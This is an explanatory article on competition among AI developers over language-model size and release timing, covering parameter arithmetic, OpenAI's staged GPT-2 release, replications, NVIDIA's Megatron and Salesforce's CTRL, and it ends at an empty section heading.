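# Competition over model size and release timing among AI developers, from GPT-2 and CTRL to 2026

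## Parameter counts and what counts as a release

Since 2019, AI developers have competed publicly over the size of their language models and when they release them. A language model is a program that learns from text to predict what comes next, and its size is usually measured by the number of parameters it contains. The full version of GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, had about 1.5 billion parameters. By 2026 developers were announcing models with more than a trillion. In many of these announcements, the developer claimed that its model was the largest of some kind, often soon after a rival had made a similar claim. The reasons for a release's timing are harder to establish than a model's size, since companies seldom give all their reasons. Any answer depends on what a parameter count measures and what exactly the developer released, and news reports are often unclear about both.

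### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A parameter is one of the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. Parameters start out random, so the untrained model's predictions are useless. During training, a program feeds the model text, measures how far off each prediction was, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. When training stops, the parameters stay fixed. Engineers also call parameters weights, and anyone with the file of weights and a program to run it can run the model.

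Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), describes its method of dividing text as a middle ground between working letter by letter and word by word. The method gives a common string of letters its own token and splits a rare word into several, using a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) applied the same method to 16.2 billion words and got 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. Developers choose their own vocabularies, so a trillion tokens at one company is not quite the same amount of text as a trillion at another.

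Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For most language models of the ordinary kind a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds four more. A model with 1.5 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations. Repeated text counts each time it is used in training, so *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, includes the number of passes through the data as a separate factor.

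Kaplan and colleagues leave out the computation needed to relate each token to the others in the same passage. They show that this computation is small as long as the model's width (explained below) is well above one twelfth of the passage length in tokens. GPT-2 easily meets this condition, because its width is 1,600 and one twelfth of its 1,024-token passage length is about 85. For a model that reads passages of 100,000 tokens, one twelfth is more than 8,000, and the short formula can give too low an estimate.

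### How a design fixes the count

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers with the same structure. The model represents each token as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, using four square tables of d × d parameters. A feed-forward step then expands the list to a greater length f, the inner width, using a table of d × f parameters, and shrinks it back using another of f × d. A layer thus has about 4d² + 2df parameters. The model also has a token table outside the layers, with one row of d numbers for each entry in the vocabulary, which adds vocabulary × d parameters.

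For the full GPT-2, Radford and colleagues give 48 layers, a width of 1,600, a vocabulary of 50,257 and a maximum passage of 1,024 tokens. They do not give the inner width, but they write that the model largely follows its predecessor. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues report in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* that the predecessor has a width of 768 and an inner width of 3,072, four times as much. They also used one token table for both input and output, so it counts only once. If GPT-2's inner width is also four times its width (f = 4d), each layer has 12d² parameters, and the total is calculated as follows.

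| Part of GPT-2 | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 48 layers | 48 × 12 × 1,600² | 1,474,560,000 |
| Token table | 50,257 × 1,600 | 80,411,200 |
| Table of positions in the passage | 1,024 × 1,600 | 1,638,400 |
| Sum | | 1,556,609,600 |

The result is about 1.56 billion, while the paper gives 1,542 million. But six months after the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* gave the size as 1,558 million, and OpenAI wrote in the notes to its code, *gpt-2*, that its original counts "were wrong due to an error". The table's total is still about a million short because it leaves out small terms that Kaplan and colleagues also omit. The close match with the corrected figure is good evidence for the assumed inner width. The same arithmetic gives 124 million for the smallest GPT-2, which the paper lists at 117 million and OpenAI later corrected to 124 million.

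Some of the variation in published parameter counts comes from differing conventions, not error. Kaplan and colleagues exclude the token and position embedding tables because their results line up better without them, which gives the full GPT-2 1.47 billion parameters. This choice matters more for small models, since the two tables make up a third of the smallest GPT-2 but a twentieth of the largest. In *MegatronLM*, NVIDIA padded GPT-2's vocabulary to 51,200 entries because the hardware works faster with round sizes. At the full GPT-2's width, the padding would add 1.5 million parameters that correspond to no text. A lead of one or two percent over a rival's model may therefore reflect only choices like these.

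### Total and active parameters

In the design described so far, which engineers call dense, every token passes through all the parameters in every layer. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network in some or all layers with many separate ones, called experts, and a small routing network picks only a few of them to process each token.

A hypothetical model has 10 billion parameters that every token uses and 64 experts of 3 billion each, counted across all layers. Each token passes through two of the experts. The model's total parameter count is 10 + 64 × 3 = 202 billion, and its active parameter count, the number used on any one token, is 10 + 2 × 3 = 16 billion. The formula for training compute uses the active number, as Epoch AI also advises. Training on one trillion tokens therefore takes about 9.6 × 10²² operations, while a dense model of 202 billion parameters would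 need 1.2 × 10²⁴, more than twelve times as many.

If the developer doubles the number of experts to 128, the total rises to 394 billion while the active count stays at 16 billion. Every expert needs space in memory and enough data to learn from, but the total can grow much faster than the amount of computation. The total is therefore not directly comparable with that of a dense model.

### Four acts under one name

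The press uses "release" to mean at least four things. A developer may announce a trained model in a paper or blog post and share nothing else. It may publish the code, which lets others train a model of the same design if they have the data and hardware. It may publish the trained weights for anyone to download and run, which is known as releasing open weights. Or it may keep the weights on its own computers and offer a service that takes users' text and returns text.

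Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranks ways of releasing a model on six levels from fully closed to fully open. Her scheme separates access to the model itself from access to the parts that help others reproduce it, such as training code and a technical paper. A model can be fully closed under this scheme even if its developer has publicly announced it. The term "open source" is used even more loosely. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), it commonly refers both to models whose weights anyone can download while other parts stay private and to models released with their source code and training data.

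How much outsiders can verify about a model's size depends on what the developer has made public. If they have the weights, they can count the parameters exactly. With only the code and a configuration, they can calculate the size of the design, as in the table above, but can't confirm that anyone finished training it. If there is only an announcement, they have to trust the stated size. They can usually learn little about size from a service, although Solaiman mentions a case in which researchers worked out the sizes of OpenAI's later GPT-3 models by testing them through the company's service.

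A developer can close a service or bar a user, but it cannot recall published weights once thousands of people have copied them. How useful those weights are to someone depends partly on their hardware. At the common two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory.

A developer can spread these acts over time through staged release, which means publishing a model in steps with time between them to study misuse. The steps may be model sizes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the smallest version of GPT-2 came out first. The steps may also be kinds of access. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposes releasing the paper and the outline of the design first, then a service, and finally the weights. A model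 released in stages has several release dates, so a statement that one company released before another is incomplete unless it specifies the act.

Solaiman lists competition, intellectual property and fear of misuse as reasons to withhold training code and similar material. An outsider cannot easily tell from the withholding alone whether a company fears misuse or is guarding a lead. Telling them apart takes other evidence, such as what the company wrote at the time or what it did after a rival published the same thing.

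### Size records

A size record is a claim that a model is the largest of a stated kind. NVIDIA called one of its models "the largest transformer based language model ever trained", which limits the comparison to transformer language models but includes any that have been trained, whether or not anyone outside the developer can use them. Strictly, the claim can only cover models that NVIDIA knew of, since a company may train a model without disclosing it.

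The limits allow two developers to hold a record at once. Suppose a company called Alder trains a dense model of 40 billion parameters and offers it through a paid service. A month later, Birch publishes the weights of a dense model of 15 billion, and no one has published a larger set. Alder can truthfully claim to have trained the largest language model ever, and Birch to have released the largest that anyone can download. If a third company, Cedar, then announces the mixture of experts from the earlier example, it takes Alder's record with 202 billion total parameters. Alder still has the largest dense model, and its model still does more computation on each token because it uses 40 billion parameters per token, while Cedar's uses 16 billion. A headline that shortens any of these claims to "world's largest AI model" is false or at best meaningless.

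A parameter count is useful for public comparison because it is a single number that readers can compare without technical knowledge. The developer also knows it before training begins, because the model's design fixes it. Training compute is harder to measure and define. The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* accept compute estimates with an error of up to 30 percent and need a list of rules for what to include. For example, the compute used to generate synthetic training text counts if the text is not publicly accessible, but the compute used for failed experiments does not.

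Research also gave some support to using size as a measure. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error falls steadily as parameters increase, by about 5 percent for each doubling, and that the shape of the network hardly matters. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the error of GPT-2's 48-layer design. Error falls this way only if the model has enough data and training, which a parameter count doesn't measure. Researchers later changed their minds about how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data, a problem known as compute-optimal training.

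The Commission's guidelines show that a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. They list eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The largest used the least training compute, 7.5 × 10²² operations, because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens. The smallest was trained on 36 trillion tokens and used 1.3 × 10²³ operations. The Commission presumes that a model is "general-purpose" based partly on whether its training compute exceeds 10²³ operations, a threshold that the smallest model passes and the largest does not. Its *General FAQ* describes that amount of compute as typical for a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large dataset.

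The parameter count also does not show how a model was trained. Further training on human ratings, for example, can change how a model answers without adding parameters. The count does not measure ability either, even among models of one family trained on the same data. Radford and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 and found that accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage rose with size, from 46 percent for the smallest model to 63 percent for the largest. But on a test that asked for a missing common noun in a children's book, the second-largest model scored 93.45 percent, while the largest, with twice the parameters, scored 93.30 percent.

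## GPT-2: release in stages by model size, February to August 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model in four sizes but published the weights of only the smallest. The largest had about 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it withheld the larger versions out of concern that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abusive posts.

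OpenAI released the smallest model with a technical paper and code for generating text. It withheld the training text, the training code and the weights of the three larger versions. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months. By the end of those six months, it had released two more versions.

| Released | Size first stated | Corrected size | Published with it |
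|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 117 million | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May 2019 | 345 million | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August 2019 | 762 million | 774 million | Report on social impacts, template for a model-sharing agreement |
| Still withheld in August | 1,542 million | 1,558 million | |

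Because of OpenAI's counting error, texts from early 2019 call the two smallest versions 117M and 345M, and later ones 124M and 355M.

### Why OpenAI divided the release by size

Solaiman and colleagues explain the reasoning in the report on social impacts, starting from the observation that larger models tend to perform better, particularly at producing coherent text reliably. In February, OpenAI had written that even its largest model needed a few tries to give a good sample, and succeeded about half the time on subjects common in its training text. Someone who wanted to flood a website with fake reviews would therefore have to read the output and discard the failures, which would limit how much they could post. A more reliable model requires less of this work. When OpenAI decided on the May release, it considered how easily each model size produced coherent text and how much work people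 had to do.

If risk rises with model size, a developer can release the smallest model first, look for misuse where it would do the least harm, and use what it finds to decide whether to release the next one. Staged release also gives researchers time to work on detecting generated text, and the public time to become more sceptical of what they read.

Tests during the delay partly supported this reasoning. The detector that OpenAI published in May was tested on equal numbers of human and model-written texts, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. It scored 88 percent on text from the smallest model and 74 percent on text from the largest. But when OpenAI restricted the models to the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the scores rose to 97 and 93 percent. The 19-point rise for the largest model was bigger than the gap between the smallest and largest models under either setting.

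Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and her co-author Miles McCain asked readers whether news stories were credible. GPT-2 had written the stories as continuations of a real *New York Times* article, and a person had picked the most readable ones. Solaiman and colleagues report that readers found stories from the 355M model credible about 66 percent of the time. For both the 774M and 1.5B models the figure was around 75 percent, statistically similar to the rating of real articles. In a second study, Kreps and McCain used generated stories without having a person select them. The step from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters again made less difference than the step from 355 million to 774 million. On this measure, the 1.5B model, which OpenAI withheld longest, added little to the 774M model published in August, although it had twice as many parameters. OpenAI could not have known this in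 February, and one purpose of the delay was to find out such things.

Other developers' progress, as well as model size, affected when OpenAI released GPT-2. In its May update, OpenAI wrote that many others could already train a system about as capable as the 355M model, and that this had informed its decision. Withholding a model reduces misuse only if the people who would misuse it can't get an equally good one elsewhere, so OpenAI treated other developers' progress as a reason that waiting would achieve less. It did not state a wish to publish first.

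### Monitoring and research partners

Solaiman and colleagues divide potential misusers into three groups: people with few skills or resources, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and highly skilled groups, such as state-sponsored ones. OpenAI watched public websites and anonymous forums for signs of the first two. It found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by the May release. Solaiman and colleagues attribute this interest to media coverage of GPT-2, so the announcement may have attracted some of the people OpenAI was worried about. State-sponsored groups were much harder to observe, and Solaiman and colleagues expected the staged release to affect mainly the less capable misusers.

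OpenAI wrote in August that a detector in actual use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate, while existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. To see why the difference matters, suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a language model. A detector that is right 95 percent of the time catches 9,500 of these, but it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 human posts, so about five in six flags are wrong. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it catches 9,990 and wrongly flags 990.

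OpenAI also gave selected researchers access to the larger models before the public had them. By August it had four partners. Cornell studied how easily generated text deceives people, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use the model, and the University of Oregon studied its biases. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's output after the model was trained further on a particular subject. The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. They found that it picked up the ideology of each fairly quickly, and that this training made its text much harder for an existing detector to recognise.

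The sharing agreement limited partners to internal research and barred them from passing the model on. They had to report on their work every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could then refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this approach was hard to extend to more partners, since each agreement took extensive negotiation and each one added made a leak more likely.

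### Coordination between laboratories

The delay's effect depended heavily on what people outside OpenAI did. If one laboratory withholds a model and another publishes an equally capable one a week later, the first loses the benefits of publishing and prevents almost no harm. If both wait, they gain time to study the risks. Each would therefore like to know the other's plans, but laboratories usually keep their results private until they publish a paper.

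Solaiman and colleagues write that, before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether or how quickly other laboratories would develop and publish similar systems. Afterwards, it could still learn little about the progress of most replication attempts. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI described these conversations as difficult because they involved talking candidly about proprietary systems and it was unclear whom to approach at each organisation.

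Solaiman and colleagues conclude that AI laboratories need reliable channels for communicating with one another, since the effect of one laboratory's publication decision often depends on what others decide. They don't specify what form the channels should take, and encourage laboratories to experiment. In March, OpenAI co-hosted a meeting on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and research groups, and in June the two began a joint project on the subject.

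Several groups held models back. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence presented Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 that they had trained to write fake news so they could study how to detect it. They did not release the larger versions at that point, but gave some researchers early access and discussed their threat analysis with other laboratories, including OpenAI. Hugging Face, a language software company, released a demonstration chatbot based on GPT-2 but decided against releasing its large GPT-2 model. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345M version of its text generator, HAIM, and noted that this was the same size as the public versions of Grover and GPT-2.

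OpenAI wrote that the Grover team and Hugging Face had explicitly adopted staged releases similar to its own. OpenAI had an interest in showing that it had influenced others, but the groups' actions are consistent with the claim. AI21's comparison also suggests that developers had come to use the model sizes already public to judge what they could release without controversy.

### Connor Leahy's replication

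On 6 June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that he had spent about 200 hours on the project and €600 to €800 on cloud services for preparing the training text, testing the code and running experiments. He trained the model for about a week on a large cluster of Google's machine-learning chips, which he used for free through a Google programme for researchers.

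Leahy, a student, had already published a model slightly larger than OpenAI's 355M version, and he pointed out that it was "technically the largest GPT2 model currently publicly available". He planned to publish the full-sized model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

A week later, on 13 June, Leahy announced in a post called *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he had changed his mind and would not release the model. Solaiman and colleagues report that he decided this after discussions with researchers, which fits the condition he had set himself. In a later interview, the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, he said more generally that someone will eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that it should be possible for them not to release it. By then he had co-founded EleutherAI, which published its own language models, and he was explaining its policy, so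 his remarks are weak evidence of what persuaded him in 2019.

Leahy's model was also weaker than GPT-2. In the notes to his code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, he wrote that he could not match GPT-2's full performance and did not know why. After OpenAI released the full model in November, he published his own and called it "inferior". His decision shows that someone outside the large laboratories was willing to hold back a model when others asked, but withholding this one kept less from the public than its parameter count suggests.

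### Criticism and OpenAI's replies

Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and co-wrote the announcement, recalls in *Import AI 375* (2024) that people saw it variously as strange marketing, as a violation of academic norms and the openness in the company's name, or as the work of young people making claims about a world they didn't understand. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported more divided opinion, with some researchers calling the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

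GPT-2 brought OpenAI a great deal of attention, and the announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. OpenAI responded that it had expected for some time to publish less. The announcement quoted the company's charter, written nearly a year earlier, which predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. OpenAI also did much of what it had promised, including the public review after six months, and put considerable work into the partnerships and detection research. This makes it unlikely that the misuse concern was only a pretext. OpenAI may also have welcomed the publicity, but its public statements don't show how much each motive mattered.

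The complaint about academic norms was partly practical, because other scientists could not properly check or repeat the work. OpenAI had not published its training code, so when Leahy tried to replicate GPT-2, he was unsure of several training settings and had to make an educated guess about how OpenAI had prepared the training text. His model performed worse than the original, and he could not tell whether he had made a mistake or OpenAI had done something its paper did not mention. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the Brown University students who published their own replication in August, write in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) that they tried several times to contact the GPT-2 researchers for details, without success. OpenAI's partnerships and published samples only partly addressed this complaint, because they let outsiders study what the larger models produced but not how OpenAI had trained them.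 The partners also needed OpenAI's permission to publish.

Others doubted that the delay could make much difference. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* reported that most critics in language research objected that the model resembled published designs and that much of its improvement seemed to come from more data and computing power. On this view, anyone with enough money could build the same thing. The essay still defended OpenAI's decision and argued that it was valuable to learn what a familiar design could do with more resources. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post on the website of the teaching and research group fast.ai, set out a case for publishing the model. It questioned how much scale was really involved in the abuse "at scale" that OpenAI said it feared. Its author did not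 claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model, but thought that the arguments for release had received too little careful attention.

OpenAI had acknowledged in its February announcement that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. It said only that its approach would limit the number of organisations able to do so at first, and give the field more time to discuss the implications. Leahy's small bill understates the cost of replication, because Google supplied the computing power for his main training run. Clark cites a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, which many companies and laboratories could afford but few individuals could. The rapid fall in that cost was a more serious problem for OpenAI. Clark put it at about $250 by 2024, and concluded that no one can control a technology that becomes so much cheaper in five years.

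The Grover team made a different argument for openness, even though it had held back its own larger models. According to Solaiman and colleagues, Rowan Zellers and his co-authors found that their largest model could identify text from Grover models with 92 percent accuracy. They argued that developers should release large generators to help people defend against fake text. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release had benefits, but replied that it also makes misuse possible and that no defence is perfect. OpenAI's later experiments weakened the case for release further. A detector built on RoBERTa, a much smaller model that does not generate text, recognised the output of the full GPT-2 about 95 percent of the time. Training such a detector requires samples of the generator's text, which a developer can publish without releasing the generator.

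In hindsight, Clark thinks OpenAI predicted the right kinds of misuse but misjudged their timing and severity. Most came years later, with far better models. He also regrets that OpenAI did not back each warning with an experiment, as it did for fake news articles. And he suspects that the slow release backfired, because people were "driven by a desire to 'prove us wrong'" and so produced more models of GPT-2's class than they would have if OpenAI had just published it. He gives CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover as examples. OpenGPT-2 fits this explanation, since Solaiman and colleagues report that Gokaslan and Cohen published it partly to show that replication was feasible. Grover fits poorly, because its developers adopted the same caution as OpenAI. Clark's suspicion is hard to test, because no one can observe how many replications there would have been without the delay.

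By August the delay had lasted longer than some critics expected. OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, unless its partners' findings or misuse of the 774M version gave it a reason to wait. Several organisations had built systems capable of training a model as large as the full GPT-2 or had publicly discussed training larger ones, and NVIDIA had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters. But according to OpenAI, no one had publicly released a language model with 1,558 million parameters as of 20 August 2019.

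## Megatron, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL: models that matched or passed the withheld GPT-2, August to November 2019

On 22 August 2019, two days after OpenAI said that no one had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published the weights of OpenGPT-2, their replication with 1.5 billion parameters. In September, the business software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model called CTRL, and the Grover team publicly released its largest model. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November. Before any of these releases, NVIDIA, which makes processors for training neural networks, had announced a model several times larger, but the public could not download it.

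| Date in 2019 | Model | Parameters | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, by the 20th | NVIDIA's Megatron-LM | 8.3 billion | Code, and later the weights of a much smaller model |
| 20 August | GPT-2, third size | 774 million | Weights |
| 22 August | OpenGPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Weights and training text |
| September | CTRL | 1.63 billion | Weights |
| 17 September | Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | Weights, until then open only to researchers |
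| 5 November | GPT-2, full size | 1.558 billion | Weights and a detector |

### NVIDIA's 8.3-billion-parameter model

Training a model requires memory for its parameters and for additional numbers used to adjust each one, which in 2019 limited model size in practice. NVIDIA could fit a model of 1.2 billion parameters on one of its V100 processors (GPUs), which had 32 gigabytes of memory. Developers could already speed up training by giving each of many GPUs a complete copy of the model and different text, but this does not help when a single copy is too large for one GPU.

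NVIDIA's engineers avoided the limit by dividing every layer among several GPUs. In the feed-forward step, each GPU holds some columns of the first table, so it can calculate its own share of the expanded list. It then applies a simple function to each number in its share, without waiting for the other GPUs. Each GPU also holds the matching rows of the second table, and it multiplies its numbers by these to get a partial result. The GPUs then add up their partial results, which takes one exchange of data.

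Dividing the first table by rows would have left each GPU with only part of every number in the expanded list. The GPUs would have needed an extra exchange before applying the function, because applying it to each part and adding the results gives a different answer from applying it to the sum. The engineers divided the attention step in a similar way. In total, each layer needs four exchanges per training step, two for making predictions and two for working out the adjustments.

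NVIDIA divided its 8.3-billion-parameter model among 8 GPUs and trained 64 copies together, using 512 GPUs. A single GPU training the 1.2-billion-parameter model had sustained 39 trillion operations per second, so 512 GPUs at that rate would have performed about 20 quadrillion. NVIDIA reached 15.1 quadrillion, or 76 percent of that. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) reports that training took 9.2 days and about 1.2 × 10²² operations.

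NVIDIA justified the project by saying that training the largest model had recently been the best way to improve results in language processing, and said it was publishing the code so that others could reproduce and extend the work. It ran all its experiments on its own DGX SuperPOD supercomputer. NVIDIA sells GPUs and gains if other developers conclude that they need 512 of them, so the project probably also served as advertising, though NVIDIA did not give that as a motive. Its announcement does not discuss misuse.

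NVIDIA described the model as "5.6x the size of GPT-2", though the ratio is 5.3 with OpenAI's corrected parameter count for GPT-2. Shoeybi and colleagues call the model the largest transformer ever trained, but elsewhere make the narrower claim that it is the largest transformer-based language model "that has been published". NVIDIA had published only a description of it. The paper announces the release of the code, along with the weights of a "smaller portable model". The model in NVIDIA's catalogue, *Megatron LM 345M*, has 345 million parameters, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* directs users to the same one. Neither source offers the weights of the 8.3-billion-parameter model, and there is no sign that NVIDIA ever released them.

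The 345 million in the small model's name is the parameter count OpenAI had published for a GPT-2 of the same shape before correcting its counts. The catalogue lists 24 layers and a width of 1,024, which gives about 355 million parameters by the arithmetic used earlier for GPT-2.

NVIDIA did not say why it kept back the larger weights. The word "portable" suggests the reason was convenience, since few people outside large companies had the hardware to use an 8.3-billion-parameter model, though there may have been others. The effect on the public was similar to that of OpenAI's decision in February, but NVIDIA did not present the weights as withheld, so it did not have to justify the decision.

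NVIDIA's largest model did modestly better than the full GPT-2 on one of the tests OpenAI had used, guessing the last word of a passage correctly 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 63.2 percent. A Megatron model with 2.5 billion parameters, also larger than GPT-2, scored only 61.5 percent. NVIDIA used a harder version of the test, without a filter that rules out very common words, and trained on different text, so the differences in score can't be attributed to size alone. The code probably mattered more to other developers than the scores did, because it let them train models too large for the memory of a single GPU.

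### OpenGPT-2 and the case that replication was easy

Gokaslan and Cohen assumed that OpenAI's delay could work only if GPT-2 was difficult to replicate. They write in *OpenGPT-2* that they were two master's students with no previous experience of language modelling, and that training the model from scratch with their code took an estimated $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Google supplied the computing through its programme for researchers. They say slower methods would cost considerably less, and conclude that a very large number of interested people could replicate GPT-2.

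The students relied heavily on work that others had published. They adapted the Grover team's code and kept most of its training settings, used the program for dividing text into tokens that OpenAI had released with the smaller GPT-2 models, and started their data collection from an existing program for gathering web pages. The cautious developers had therefore made replication easier. This does little to weaken the students' argument, because someone planning misuse could download the same tools. Money was a bigger obstacle for such a person, who could not count on free access to Google's chips.

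OpenAI had published only part of GPT-2's training text, so the students had to rebuild it. They collected web pages linked on the discussion site Reddit, keeping links with more than three upvotes. They extracted the text, kept only English, and removed near-duplicates and documents shorter than 128 tokens. They also removed Wikipedia, because several tests use it. They could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's. They then published the collection.

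By the autumn of 2019, OpenAI's competitors commonly used OpenWebText, an approximate substitute for the text that OpenAI had withheld. NVIDIA's 174 gigabytes of training text included a version of it, along with RealNews, the news collection assembled for Grover. Salesforce used a modified version of OpenWebText for CTRL.

Connor Leahy's replication in June had fallen short of GPT-2. The Brown students did better, reporting prediction errors similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tested. OpenGPT-2 was therefore a reasonable substitute for the model OpenAI was still withholding, and the public could obtain it from 22 August.

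The students also cited the Grover team's finding that large language models are good at recognising generated text, and wrote that releasing their own model was "a reasonable first step" towards countering abuse. They presented this as a judgement and ran no detection experiment, so their case for release depended mostly on the claim that replication was easy. If many others could produce the same model, publishing one more copy would add little danger and might help defenders.

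Their post mentions the 774M GPT-2, so they finished writing it after OpenAI released that model in August. They must have begun training earlier. Nothing in the post suggests that they hurried to publish before OpenAI, although they said they wanted to show that OpenAI's strategy was based on a mistaken assumption.

### CTRL and control codes

A user normally steers a language model with a prompt, the opening words that the model continues. A prompt gives only loose control because the same opening can lead in many directions. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that also takes a control code, a label for the kind of text the user wants.

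An ordinary language model calculates the probability of a text x by multiplying together the probability of each token given the tokens before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

CTRL makes every one of these probabilities depend on the code c as well:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) × …

Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL on 140 gigabytes of text, cut into passages of 256 or 512 tokens that each began with a code marking the source. Amazon product reviews received the code "Reviews", for instance, and stories from a Reddit forum for horror fiction "Horror". No one had to label the text by hand, because the source of each passage was already known. The model learned which words tend to follow each code, so a user can supply a code to get text of that kind.

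Keskar and colleagues showed the effect of CTRL's control codes by giving the model the same opening words, "A knife", with two different codes. With "Reviews", it wrote a favourable product review in which the customer's husband uses the knives to cut up meat. With "Horror", it wrote a scene with a screaming woman and a weeping spider. If a further code specifies a review's star rating, the model can write a complaint or a recommendation without any opening words.

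The codes can also be used to estimate which source a text most likely came from. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given a text is proportional to p(x | c) × p(c), where p(c) is the probability assigned to the code beforehand. All sources were given equal prior probability, because otherwise the largest ones dominated, so the ranking depends only on how likely the text is under each code. The ranking was fragile. When Keskar and colleagues removed the full stop from the sentence "Global warming is a lie", the top-ranked source changed from a forum for unpopular opinions to one for simple explanations.

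None of this depended on CTRL being the largest public model, but its developers claimed that record in both the paper's conclusion and the sentence introducing the model in Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, calling it "the largest publicly released language model to date".

### Where CTRL's extra parameters were

CTRL's size record depends on the words "publicly released", because Megatron was much larger, with 8.3 billion parameters. Keskar and colleagues cite both Megatron and OpenGPT-2, so they knew of the larger model and may have chosen the wording to exclude it. The exclusion was fair if releasing a model means publishing its weights. The Grover team removed the last restriction on Grover-Mega on 17 September, but that model doesn't undermine CTRL's claim, whichever became public first, because it was smaller, with about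 1.5 billion parameters.

The claim is therefore true for 1.63 billion parameters against roughly 1.5 billion. The published designs show where the difference came from. CTRL has 48 layers, a width of 1,280, an inner width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens, and it uses one token table for both input and output. Using the formula from the first section, each layer has

4 × 1,280² + 2 × 1,280 × 8,192 = 27,525,120 parameters.

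The table below gives totals for both models, calculated the same way from their published designs, not counted from the released files.

| Part | Full GPT-2 | CTRL |
|---|---|---|
| 48 layers | 1,475 million | 1,321 million |
| Token table | 80 million | about 320 million |
| Table of positions | 2 million | none |
| Sum | 1,557 million | about 1,641 million |

CTRL's total comes out slightly above the published 1.63 billion because "roughly 250,000" is a rounded figure. A vocabulary a few thousand tokens smaller would account for most of the gap. CTRL has no parameters for positions because it encodes them with a fixed formula, whereas GPT-2 learns its position encodings.

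CTRL has more parameters than GPT-2 only because its token table is about 240 million parameters larger. GPT-2's layers have about 150 million more parameters than CTRL's. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, CTRL would have had a token table of 64 million parameters and a total of about 1.39 billion, 11 percent below GPT-2. Kaplan and colleagues leave the token and position tables out of their parameter counts, which makes GPT-2 the larger model by their method.

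Keskar and colleagues explain that a large vocabulary helps with rare words and lets the model write a given text in fewer tokens. A 256-token passage in CTRL thus covers more text than it would with a smaller vocabulary, which was useful because limited memory had forced them to train on short passages. The model also uses the token table to score every possible next token. The table's size therefore doesn't show that Salesforce padded the model to win a record, but "largest" did not mean that CTRL had more capacity in its layers than GPT-2.

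Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL on 1,024 passages at a time for 800,000 steps. If the passages had 256 tokens, that makes about 210 billion tokens and, by the usual formula, 2 × 10²¹ operations. If they had 512 tokens, both figures double. CTRL therefore took between a sixth and a third of the training computation that NVIDIA reported for Megatron.

### Salesforce's reasons for releasing at once

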